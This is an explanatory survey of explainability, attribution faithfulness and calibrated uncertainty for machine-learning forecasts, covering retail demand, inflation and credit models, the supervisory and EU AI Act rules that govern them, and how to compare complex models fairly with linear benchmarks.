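# Explainability and calibrated uncertainty for machine-learning forecasts used in policy and business decisions

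## Forecasting models, explanations and stated uncertainty

A machine-learning forecast is a prediction of a future quantity, such as next week's sales or next year's inflation, made by a model that a computer has fitted to past data. Retailers, banks, ministries and central banks use such forecasts to decide how much to order, lend or spend, and where to set interest rates. Explainability methods deal with how a model gets from its inputs to its forecast, and calibration methods deal with whether the probabilities attached to forecasts match how often the predicted outcomes occur.

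A grocer placing an order needs both an explanation of the sales forecast and a statement of its uncertainty. If the grocer orders too much, fresh stock rots; if too little, shelves empty and customers leave. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) observes that the person placing the order usually also asks whether a high forecast comes from a rising trend, a promotion, or the usual weekly pattern. The answer affects the next order, because a promotion ends and a trend may not. According to *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting* (Iyer, 2026), merchants also act on the explanation itself, ordering stock and planning promotions based on the "lift", the part of the forecast that the model attributes to the promotion.

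The grocer also needs to know how uncertain the forecast is. Suppose an unsold unit costs €1 and a missed sale costs €3. One more unit is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it, times €3, exceeds the chance of throwing it away, times €1. The two balance at the 75% quantile of demand, the level that demand stays at or below 75% of the time. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, and *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to order the quantile c<sub>u</sub>/(c<sub>u</sub> + c<sub>o</sub>) of demand, where c<sub>u</sub> is the cost of ordering one unit too few and c<sub>o</sub> the cost of ordering one too many. If demand follows a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, the best order is about 113. If the mean is still 100 but the standard deviation is 40, the best order is about 127.

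### How four kinds of model produce a forecast

A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds the results to a constant. If the coefficient on wage growth is 0.3, an extra point of wage growth adds 0.3 points to the inflation forecast when the other inputs stay the same, whatever the state of the economy. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for economic data, describes this transparency as inherent to linear models. The transparency extends only to the model. A coefficient does not establish that wages cause inflation, and when two inputs move together, the fitting procedure can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on the forecasts.

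A decision tree makes predictions by sorting cases into groups. *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report to the G20 from the Bank for International Settlements, gives the example of a tree that divides people by whether they have a university degree, then by years of experience, then by industry. The tree predicts a new person's income as the average income of the past cases in the same final group. A random forest grows hundreds of such trees, each on a different random sample of the data, and averages their predictions. Averaging helps because a single deep tree tends to fit chance patterns in its own sample.

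Gradient boosting also uses many trees but builds them in sequence. The first tree makes a rough forecast. The next tree predicts the first one's errors, and the procedure adds a fraction of that prediction to the forecast, then repeats the step hundreds of times. LightGBM, the program that Iyer audits alongside a neural network, works this way. In both tree methods, the forecast stays flat while an input moves between two of the trees' dividing lines and jumps when it crosses one, so the forecast responds to a price cut in steps.

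Random forests and gradient boosting are tree ensembles, which are models that combine many decision trees. Staff at the European Central Bank already use a close relative of the random forest to assess risks to the inflation outlook.

A neural network passes data through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed non-linear function and sends the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the final output fits past outcomes. Kechyn's grocery forecaster uses one shared set of weights to turn 90 days of sales and promotion records into forecasts for the next 16 days, for each of 174,685 combinations of store and item.

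Only the linear regression has coefficients that a person can read as effects. A neural network has weights, but the effect of a weight near the input depends on everything downstream of it and on the values of the other inputs. A tree ensemble has no coefficients. It consists of small rules that are each easy to follow, but a forest of 500 trees with 100 final groups each contains 50,000 of them, and every forecast averages 500. Such models are called black-box models because their formulas are too large or tangled for a person to see how the inputs produce the output. A non-linear model can still be easy to read if it is small, such as a single tree with four questions, and even a linear regression may be hard to read if it uses 300 overlapping indicators. Black-box models create a practical problem for central banks because, according to the BIS report, staff who cannot tell which inputs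 drive a forecast find it hard to say publicly why they expect inflation to rise.

The word "ensemble" causes some confusion because it has three meanings in forecasting. A tree ensemble is one model, fitted by one procedure, and most of its trees would forecast badly alone. An ensemble can also be an average of several complete models, such as a linear regression, a forest and a neural network, each of which could be used alone. To explain such an average, an analyst has to explain every member and account for the weights. In meteorology, an ensemble is many runs of one physical weather model from slightly different starting conditions.

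### Point, interval and density forecasts

A point forecast is a single number, such as inflation of 2.4% or 100 units. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 1.6% to 3.2% with 90% probability. A density forecast is a probability distribution for the outcome, from which a user can work out any interval or quantile, including the quantile the grocer uses to set an order. The Bank of England has long published its inflation forecasts in this form.

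Anyone can attach a range to a forecast, so users need a way to judge ranges. The simplest measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. Coverage is one aspect of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Sharpness is how narrow the stated ranges are. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, the standard reference for both terms, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) stress that sharpness can be judged from the forecasts alone, whereas judging calibration also requires the outcomes.

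A simulation in the same paper shows that a forecaster can be well calibrated and still of no use. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Here μ represents everything a well-informed forecaster could know at the time. The ideal forecaster sees μ and states the true distribution for that round. The "climatological" forecaster (the weather term for someone who works from the long-run record) ignores μ and always states the same distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the distribution of outcomes pooled across all rounds.

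| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 |

The two have practically the same coverage, but the climatological intervals are about 40% wider. Their reliability also varies with μ, because the 90% interval always runs from roughly −2.3 to 2.3. When μ is 2, outcomes cluster around 2 and the interval misses about 37% of them, compared with about 2% when μ is 0. The misses average out to 10% over many rounds, but the interval is least reliable when conditions are unusual, which is often when people need to make decisions.

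With a climatological forecast, the grocer places the same order every week, whether or not there is a promotion. The order that minimises cost depends on the distribution of demand given today's inputs (*Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand*, 2026), but the long-run distribution leaves those inputs out. A climatological forecast should therefore serve only as a baseline for judging other forecasts. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a study of heavy-rain forecasts, treats the long-run frequency of rain as perfectly calibrated but useful only for reference.

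Sharpness is also not enough on its own. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) points out that a forecast with all its probability on a single value is perfectly sharp but can be far from the outcome. Gneiting and colleagues propose making the ranges as narrow as possible subject to calibration, a rule most forecasters have since adopted.

### Attribution and local sensitivity

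The question "Which input mattered most?" has at least two meanings, and the answers can conflict. An attribution divides one forecast, or its difference from a reference forecast, among the inputs. Local sensitivity measures how much the forecast changes when one input changes slightly from its current value.

Sensitivity and attribution can rank the same inputs differently. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses a savings model in which future capital equals 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The second investment has a much higher sensitivity, since an extra euro there returns €10 rather than €1.05. But if a saver has put €100,000 into the first and €1,000 into the second, the first contributes €105,000 of the final capital and the second €10,000, so attribution ranks the first higher. Both rankings are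 correct, but the saver needs sensitivity to decide where to invest another euro and attribution to see where the final capital came from.

Attributions and sensitivities also have different units, as *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) notes. An attribution is in the units of the forecast, such as percentage points of inflation, while a sensitivity is in units of forecast per unit of input. Restating an energy price in dollars instead of cents can therefore change how the inputs rank by sensitivity.

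With a black-box model, the gap between an input's local sensitivity and its contribution to the output can be even wider. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives an example with one input, where the output equals the input from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2, the local sensitivity is zero. Yet the output is one point higher than at an input of 0, and the only input must account for the whole difference. An analyst who looked only at sensitivity would conclude that the input did not matter.

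Every attribution is measured from a starting set of input values, called the reference input, which was 0 in that example. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, lists the common choices: all zeros, the average of the data, or a sample of past cases. The choice determines what the forecast is compared with, so "Why is this forecast above the historical average?" and "Why is it above last month's?" can have different answers, both correct.

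Sarpong and Commey also distinguish attribution from causal effect. Kechyn makes the same distinction for retail, where a large attribution to promotions shows that the model relies on the promotion record, but not whether promotions cause sales.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can persuade readers even when it misdescribes the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers had been conflating two properties of explanations, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what the model computes, while plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose a model forecasts high ice-cream sales because the week will be hot, but the accompanying chart credits a promotion. The chart's explanation is plausible but not faithful,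 and a merchant who trusts it and repeats the promotion in a cold week will be left with unsold stock.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that neither expert approval nor better user decisions can establish that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model works. Experts cannot compare an explanation with the model's workings, because if they understood those workings they would not need the explanation. Unfaithful explanations can also improve decisions. In their thought experiment, a text classifier's "explanations" highlight random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the classifier works.

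Researchers therefore have only indirect tests of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes these tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that perfect faithfulness is unrealistic because an explanation simplifies the model and so must lose something. They suggest asking instead whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

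Even a faithful explanation can mislead if the model is wrong about the world. Iyer tested this on artificial store data in which the true effect of every promotion was known. One model, a neural network, split each forecast into ordinary sales and promotional lift. When the simulated merchants scheduled promotions in weeks of strong demand, as real merchants do, the network estimated the lift at 1.33 to 1.40 times its true size, and LightGBM estimated it at 1.26 times. The network's explanations had passed checks on their construction, stability and agreement with recorded sales. Both models had attributed to promotions sales that strong demand would have brought anyway, an error that comparing the explanations with the models could not have revealed.

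Some writers call forecasts and explanations "decision-grade" when they are good enough to act on. The term is informal and sets no legal standard; the duties of a bank or ministry come from law and its supervisors. García-García and colleagues apply the term to estimates of current GDP. They ask that each explanation refer to the data available on the day, that attributions carry uncertainty ranges, and that analysts investigate any input whose attribution has the opposite sign to the one economic theory predicts. The sign check only tests plausibility, so an unexpected sign may accurately reflect a model that has picked up a spurious correlation. In that case, the model needs fixing rather than the explanation.

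### A toy inflation forecaster

With a real black-box model nobody can read off the right explanation and compare. A very small model avoids the difficulty. Let w be excess wage growth, in percentage points above its normal rate, and e an energy price index that equals zero when energy prices are normal. The forecast for inflation, in per cent, is

forecast = 2 + 0.5w + 0.2e + 0.1we

The last term multiplies the two inputs, so the effect of each depends on the other. In this one respect, the formula resembles a tree ensemble or a neural network. It gives a forecast of 4.2% at w = 2 and e = 3, and 2% at w = e = 0.

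## What rules and supervisors require

The duties attached to a forecast depend mostly on who uses it and for what. If a central bank used the toy formula to forecast national inflation, none of the banking rules below would apply, because they cover the firms that supervisors oversee. If a commercial bank used a similar formula to estimate how many borrowers will default, its supervisor would expect it to test, document and monitor the formula. If a European lender used a model to decide on a person's loan application, that person could ask for an explanation under the EU's AI Act.

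Banking supervisors treat forecasts as a source of model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, which US banks had followed since 2011. Canada's counterpart is *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), and the UK's is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023).

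In July 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB 2025) added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models, which banks build to calculate how much capital they must hold. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) published a paper on insurers' use of AI in the same month. The AI Act also covers sectors outside finance, as does the Aqua Book, the UK government's guide to producing analysis.

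| Text | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 | Models at banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | Guidance; a bank that departs from it faces no supervisory criticism for that alone |
| ECB guide | Models that directly supervised banks use to calculate capital | Non-binding, but explains binding EU law |
| OSFI, E-23 | Models that carry risk at federally regulated financial institutions | Supervisory expectations from 1 May 2027 |
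| Prudential Regulation Authority, SS1/23 | Firms with permission to use internal capital models | Supervisory expectations since 17 May 2024 |
| IAIS paper | AI systems at insurers | Advice on applying existing principles |
| EU AI Act | Listed high-risk uses, including individual credit scoring | Binding law; duties for the listed uses start on 2 December 2027 |
| Aqua Book | Analysis for UK government decisions | Government guidance |

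The texts differ even on what a model is. SR 26-2 covers "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple spreadsheet-style arithmetic, so it might not cover the toy formula. E-23 covers any statistical technique that turns input data into results. Firms asked for a narrower definition, and OSFI replied that the breadth was deliberate. *Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) SS1/23*, a guest article published by the banking trade body UK Finance, reports that Bank of England officers read the UK statement as covering more than capital models, which seem at first to be its only subject.

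Non-binding guidance still has consequences. According to a footnote in SR 26-2, supervisors may act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. In the euro area, a bank needs the ECB's permission to use an internal capital model, and EU law sets the conditions. The ECB (2026) stressed in June that its guides create no new legal obligations. Even so, PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026) advises banks to document why they depart from a guide, because its non-binding status will not answer a supervisor's concern about risk.

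### Heavier duties for models that matter more

In all the banking texts, the amount of checking depends on the harm a bad forecast could do. Under SR 26-2, a model's materiality depends on how far its output affects business decisions and on its purpose. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier. If a bank considers a model immaterial, the bank may do little more than list it, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it material.

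E-23 has firms give each model a formal rating based on measurable factors, such as the size and growth of the portfolio it covers, and qualitative ones, such as complexity, autonomy and effects on customers. The rating determines how often reviewers examine the model, how much documentation it needs and how senior its approver must be. Suppose a bank uses the same gradient-boosting program to forecast help-desk calls and mortgage defaults. The two forecasts are equally hard to explain, but the bank could reasonably spend a few days checking the first and several months checking the second.

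In the euro area, the choice of method affects a model's tier. iason's *Argo Collection* (2025), a consultancy's detailed summary of the ECB guide, reports that the ECB expects machine-learning models to count as material more often than traditional ones, all else equal. Material models need more validation and more reporting to management.

Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) published *Managing explanations* at the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors. They observe that tiering of this kind makes explanation most important for the models that are hardest to explain, because opacity pushes a model into a higher tier. The problem is real but limited, since a higher tier also brings checks that need no explanation, such as testing the model on later data.

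### What banks must be able to explain

SR 26-2 deals with explanation in one short passage. Validators should assess a model's conceptual soundness, which for a linear regression can include checking whether the equation agrees with economic theory. A forest of 500 trees has no such equation to check. The guidance says that for some models it may be more practical to use other assessments, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". Attributions would presumably count as interpretability measures. Because the two are offered as alternatives, a bank could support a black-box model by comparing it with other models, without explaining any individual forecast. It should still document the design, the assumptions and the choice of data.

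US supervisors used to ask for more on explainability. A 2021 handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addressed it explicitly and, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, required a judgement on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, withdrew that handbook.

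SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing fast. Other kinds of AI remain in scope, including tree ensembles and neural networks built for forecasting. If a bank used a large language model to predict default rates, SR 26-2 would not cover the model, and the bank would have to choose its own controls. The OCC says the agencies plan to request information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

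The ECB is more demanding, in that it wants machine-learning models to be "adequately explainable" and their performance to justify their complexity. According to iason, this means a bank should give an economic rationale for the model's structure and inputs, and weigh any added complexity against the gain in performance. Where the relationships are too complex to follow, the bank should measure how much each input contributes, across the whole portfolio and in individual cases. Staff who want to override a model's rating of a borrower should first use explanation tools to understand what drove it.

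The ECB also recognises that the tools can fail. Banks should record how they evaluated a tool, what its limits are and whom it suits, and validators should review at least once a year whether the tools are adequate. Under the guide, explanations should be accurate as well as useful, which is close to requiring faithfulness. However, the bank chooses the criteria, so two banks could both comply while holding their attributions to very different standards. Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), another consultancy's summary, confirms that the June 2026 version of the guide keeps the machine-learning section.

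E-23 addresses explainability at nearly every stage of a model's life. Before development begins, the owner considers how much explanation the model needs. Reviewers then check whether the outputs are explainable enough for the intended use, and at deployment the firm passes explanations to the people who need them. OSFI sets no general level of explainability, and the requirement may vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy, the regulations that apply and the possible effects on customers.

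According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the UK regulator describes explainability as the extent to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. It lists a lack of explainability as one factor that makes a model complex, and it expects firms to tell users about a model's merits and limitations.

The IAIS paper gives more practical advice than the banking texts on what to do when an explanation falls short. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, supervisors should require meaningful explanations, especially where a system materially affects consumers or an insurer's solvency. An insurer could deploy a complex model only with explanation tools such as Shapley values, or use it only to challenge a traditional model. Where the risks are high or the tools are weak, the insurer could consider a simpler model. If it still wants to use a model it cannot explain well enough,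 it should add safeguards such as stricter data management and human oversight.

The form of an explanation also affects what people can do with it. In one IAIS example, a driver is told that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. This attribution does not show the driver what change would lower the premium. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also describe counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change that would have altered the result. For instance, a lender might tell a rejected applicant with an income of £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. An applicant can act on this more easily, but it reveals little about how the model weighed other factors.

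Firms that buy a model from a vendor remain responsible for it. Yet in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, about half of the firms only partly understood the AI they used, because third parties had supplied it. Canadian firms asked how to govern vendors' black-box models and what to do when a vendor will not share documentation, but their supervisor, OSFI, made no exception for either case. Other supervisors' positions vary widely. Japan's supervisor accepts that validators may have to work with the best information available, whereas the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a third-party model unfit for use if the firm does not fully understand it.

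### Trading explainability for performance

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that supervisors should sometimes accept a model that falls short of their explainability standards. They note that many guidelines don't use the word "explainability" but still require people to understand models. Boards must know enough to challenge a model, developers must document its logic, and validators must judge whether it is conceptually sound. A deep neural network may fail these requirements if a supervisor reads them strictly, and the available explanation techniques can be inaccurate or unstable. But banning such models could leave banks with worse estimates of their own risks.

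They suggest that supervisors begin by asking developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for example by showing how much better it performs across a range of scenarios. Supervisors could go further and allow models that miss the explainability standard if their performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". The shortfall would have to be limited, and supervisors would take into account how risky the use is. Banks would also need safeguards, including frequent stability tests, monitoring of outputs, human oversight and circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions.

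The authors propose tighter limits on models that set a bank's capital. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain types of exposure. They could also impose a stricter output floor, which stops a bank's own models from reducing its capital requirement too far below the standard method's figure.

There are several reasons to doubt that better performance can make up for a lack of explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote the view, from a 2023 Canadian report, that complex models do not always forecast better than interpretable ones, so there may be no trade-off in a given case. Good average performance can also hide harm. The IAIS warns that insurers may fail to notice that an opaque model underprices risks or discriminates unlawfully. When the Basel Committee, which sets global banking standards, first proposed letting banks use their own credit models,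 it objected that a black box that a bank's staff poorly understand gives no confidence in its estimates.

Timing seems to me a further difficulty.

Monitoring and circuit breakers work only once errors are visible, and a forecast of defaults over the next year takes a year to check. By then, the bank has made thousands more loans. The case for a waiver is therefore stronger for forecasts that can be checked quickly and often, such as daily demand for cash, than for long-term lending. But requiring an intuitive explanation could also rule out better estimates. The Dutch supervisors have noted that AI models can give counterintuitive results that turn out to be more accurate than those of traditional models.

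The rules have also changed since the paper appeared. The paper reviewed SR 11-7, the OCC handbook and a draft of E-23. US supervisors have withdrawn the first two, and a US bank has little need for a waiver from guidance that it may depart from without criticism. The final E-23 already permits something similar to the proposal, because a firm may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has compensating controls or can justify the use.

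### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, many of which Annex III lists by use. The list includes systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. It also includes systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits.

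Forecasts of national inflation and of a grocer's sales appear to fall outside the list because they don't evaluate people. A forecast of whether a company will default also seems to fall outside it, since the credit entry covers only natural persons. Models that calculate banks' capital requirements are harder to classify. Under a recital of the Act, systems provided for in EU law for this purpose should not count as high-risk. But EU banking rules also call for banks to use the same ratings in their lending decisions, as Management Solutions notes. A model that rates individual borrowers for both purposes could therefore be high-risk because of its role in lending.

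Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers are the firms that develop a system or have it developed, and deployers are the firms that use it. A bank that builds its own credit model is both. The system's instructions must state its accuracy and, where applicable, describe any features that help explain its output.

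Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics they used, but the article sets no minimum. The choice of metric can hide large errors. A credit model that doubled every borrower's true probability of default would still rank borrowers perfectly, so it would get a perfect score on a metric that measures only ranking, even though its stated probabilities would be badly wrong.

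Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article does not require Shapley values or any other particular technique, and a lender could give an accurate attribution that still leaves out how staff used the score.

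The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from Articles 13 and 15, so the delay may not cover it. Lenders must also follow the EU's data protection law, which already restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person.

### How uncertainty enters the rules

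Canada's E-23 repeatedly mentions explainability, but on performance it calls for firms to choose their own metrics and define the thresholds that count as a breach. It does not mention back-testing (comparing past forecasts with outcomes) or the calibration of stated probabilities.

The US guidance offers interpretability measures only as one option, but it is firmer about performance. Banks should carry out outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened, for example by back-testing. If errors persistently exceed the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

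A bank that sets its own threshold has considerable discretion. Suppose a model assigns a 2% probability of default to each of 1,000 loans. The bank expects 20 defaults, but 27 occur. If defaults are independent, a correct model would see at least 27 defaults in about 8% of years. A bank that investigates any result with less than a 10% chance would investigate this one, but a bank with a 5% cut-off would not. In practice, defaults cluster in recessions, which makes high counts more common and the threshold harder to choose. The Basel rules for market-risk models are an exception because they set numerical limits on how often daily losses may exceed the model's figure.

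In the euro area, the ECB's guide explicitly covers calibration. It explains how banks should calibrate probabilities of default to the long-run average default rate, using a historical period that represents the likely range of yearly rates. This is a narrower idea than calibration in forecasting generally. If default rates over four years were 1%, 1%, 1.5% and 4.5%, a constant forecast of 2% would match the average while being too high in three years and far too low in the fourth. That stability may suit a capital requirement, which should not collapse in good years, but the forecast would be a poor basis for deciding how much to lend next year.

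European rules also require banks to account for uncertainty by adding a margin of conservatism to an estimate, for example when a bank relies on outside data that use a different definition of default. The margin protects the bank against underestimating its losses, but it does not give a decision-maker a range. With the margin included, a capital estimate may overstate the expected default rate by design, so a bank that reuses the estimate to price loans should remove the margin first.

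The UK's SS1/23 likewise relies on adjustments and includes a principle on what firms should do when models underperform. The IAIS paper states that insurers should make sure an AI system fails safely or passes the case to a person if the system cannot provide enough confidence in unfamiliar conditions.

HM Treasury published the Aqua Book, its guidance for government analysts, in 2015, after errors in the analysis behind a rail franchise competition had forced the government to cancel it. The 2015 edition makes managing uncertainty one of its basic principles. Analysts should identify the uncertainty in their data, assumptions and methods, and tell the people who commissioned the work how it affects the results. Quality assurance should be proportionate to the risks of the decision and include checks by people independent of the analysis. The book sets no target for coverage, so a ministry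 could follow it and still publish 90% intervals that contain the outcome only 70% of the time, if nobody compares the intervals with what happened.

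## Comparing a complex model with a linear one

Before an institution tries to explain a black-box model, it should check that the model forecasts better than a linear one. The ECB already asks banks to show that a model's performance justifies its complexity. The comparison is easy to bias by accident, because the choice of data, test period and benchmark model can each determine which model appears more accurate.

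### Setting up a fair comparison

Analysts usually compare the two models on past data. They fit both to the data up to a past date, record the forecasts, then move forward a month or a quarter and repeat. Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes tested a random forest for euro area inflation this way in *Density forecasts of inflation*. They began with data up to December 2001 and added three months at a time until the end of 2022, which gave about 80 forecasts at each horizon.

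A single split into training and test data is much less reliable. *An Interpretable Machine Learning Approach in Predicting Inflation Using Payments System Data* (Badrawani, 2025) used 84 months of Indonesian data and tested its models on the last 16. The machine-learning models' errors were on average 45% smaller than those of ARIMA, a standard linear model that forecasts a series from its own past values and past errors. But on a 12-month test, ARIMA beat every machine-learning model except XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. Since dropping four months can change the ranking this much, the 45% figure is weak evidence of how the models will compare next year.

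Both models should also be given only the data that forecasters had at the time. Statistical offices revise their figures, and a study cited in *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) found that the average revision to US GDP growth exceeds one percentage point at an annual rate. *MACROCAST* therefore uses vintages, which are monthly snapshots of the data as published, and scores each forecast against the figure available about six months after the month in question. Lenza and colleagues used revised data for both the forest and the linear model. This makes the comparison between the two fair, but gives both an advantage over the professional forecasters in the same study, who had only the data available at the time.

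The benchmark should be the best linear model available. It might be an autoregression, which uses only the series' own past; a ridge regression, which handles many inputs by penalising large coefficients; or a factor model, which condenses dozens of indicators into a few common movements. Lenza and colleagues averaged 500 small linear models, each containing inflation and four randomly chosen indicators. A forest also averages many models fitted to random selections, so the main remaining difference is that trees can capture non-linear relationships.

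A weak benchmark can make a complex model look better than it is. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (Agyekum, 2026) uses 11 monthly lags of both inflation and unemployment in one of its two linear models for Canadian inflation, although two of the three standard criteria for choosing the number of lags indicated only one. Limits on computing time can also weaken a benchmark. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) caps the seasonal cycle in its ARIMA and exponential-smoothing benchmarks at 24 steps. A cap like this would prevent a model from capturing a yearly cycle in weekly data, which takes 52 steps.

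A comparison can also be unfair to the complex model if that model is trained too little. In *SynForecast* (2026), simple statistical methods had the lowest error in nine of ten comparisons with small neural networks and gradient boosting. On hourly data, however, one of the networks matched the best simple method when trained for 1,000 steps instead of 300.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Suppose the complex model's errors are 5% smaller. The Diebold–Mariano test, which two economists introduced in 1995, asks whether a gap of that size could easily be chance. For each date t, the analyst calculates the difference in squared errors:

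d<sub>t</sub> = (linear model's error)² − (complex model's error)²

A positive value means the complex model came closer. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(V/n), where V = γ<sub>0</sub> + 2(γ<sub>1</sub> + … + γ<sub>h−1</sub>)

Here n is the number of forecasts, h is the horizon, γ<sub>0</sub> is the variance of the differences and γ<sub>k</sub> is the covariance between differences k periods apart. The formula includes covariances because long-range forecasts overlap. Two 12-month forecasts made in successive months share 11 months of unforeseen events, so their errors tend to be correlated. If the two models are equally accurate, the statistic should fall between about −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of large samples.

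In short samples, the test often misses real differences. Suppose the linear model's root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error) is 1 percentage point and the complex model's is 0.95. The average difference in squared errors is then 0.0975. If the individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the forecasts look one quarter ahead, so they do not overlap, ten years of quarterly forecasts give a test statistic of only 0.77. Reaching 1.96 would take about 65 years of data. A non-significant result therefore does not show that the models are equally good.

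Overlap between forecasts makes the shortage worse. Agyekum's 12-month test has 45 monthly forecasts, which cover less than four separate years. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold's common correction multiplies the statistic by √[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h−1)/n)/n] and uses a distribution with fatter tails. The multiplier is 0.74 for 45 forecasts at 12 months and 0.99 for 57 forecasts at one month, where the correction hardly matters.

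The variance estimate can also be unusable. Agyekum obtained no statistic for XGBoost at 12 months because the estimated variance was close to zero. Carriero and colleagues give less weight to covariances at longer lags, which prevents the estimate from turning negative. They also point out that the usual critical values are slightly too strict when the complex model contains the simple one as a special case.

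Anyone who runs many tests will find some gains by luck. With 123 series and a 10% significance level, about 12 would appear to improve even if the models were equally accurate.

The test also assumes that the average difference is stable over time. If one model is more accurate in calm years and the other in crises, the overall average describes neither period. Because the errors are squared, a few months of crisis can also decide the result. Analysts should report calm and turbulent periods separately, using dates fixed in advance, such as official recession dates.

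### Results for inflation

Lenza and colleagues conclude that their forest is "competitive" with linear benchmarks. The table shows the forest's error divided by the error of each alternative, so values below 1 mean the forest had the smaller error. The comparison with the 500 linear models uses a score for whole density forecasts, and the comparison with a no-change forecast, which assumes annual inflation stays at its current rate, uses RMSE. Core inflation excludes energy and food.

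| Months ahead | Headline, against linear models | Headline, against no change | Core, against linear models | Core, against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.04 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.09 |

For headline inflation, the forest was slightly worse than the linear models at every horizon. For core inflation, it matched them at three months and was 3% to 5% better after that. These gains are small enough for rounding to matter. At six months, for example, the core scores are 0.23 and 0.24, so the true gain could be anything from zero to about 8%. The gaps were not tested with a Diebold–Mariano test.

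Much of the forest's large short-range gain over the no-change forecast comes from using months that have already happened. Three months ahead, nine of the 12 months that make up annual inflation are already known. The forest's forecast includes those nine months and the no-change forecast does not, but a linear model can include them just as easily. At 12 months ahead, when none of the months is known, the no-change forecast had the lower RMSE for both measures.

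The ranking also changed over time. For headline inflation six months ahead, the linear models did better during and after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, while the forest adapted faster to the decade of low inflation before the pandemic. Both performed poorly when inflation surged in 2021 and 2022. The forest did better on core inflation for most of the period. Lenza and colleagues recommend using it alongside linear models rather than in place of them, and ECB staff do so.

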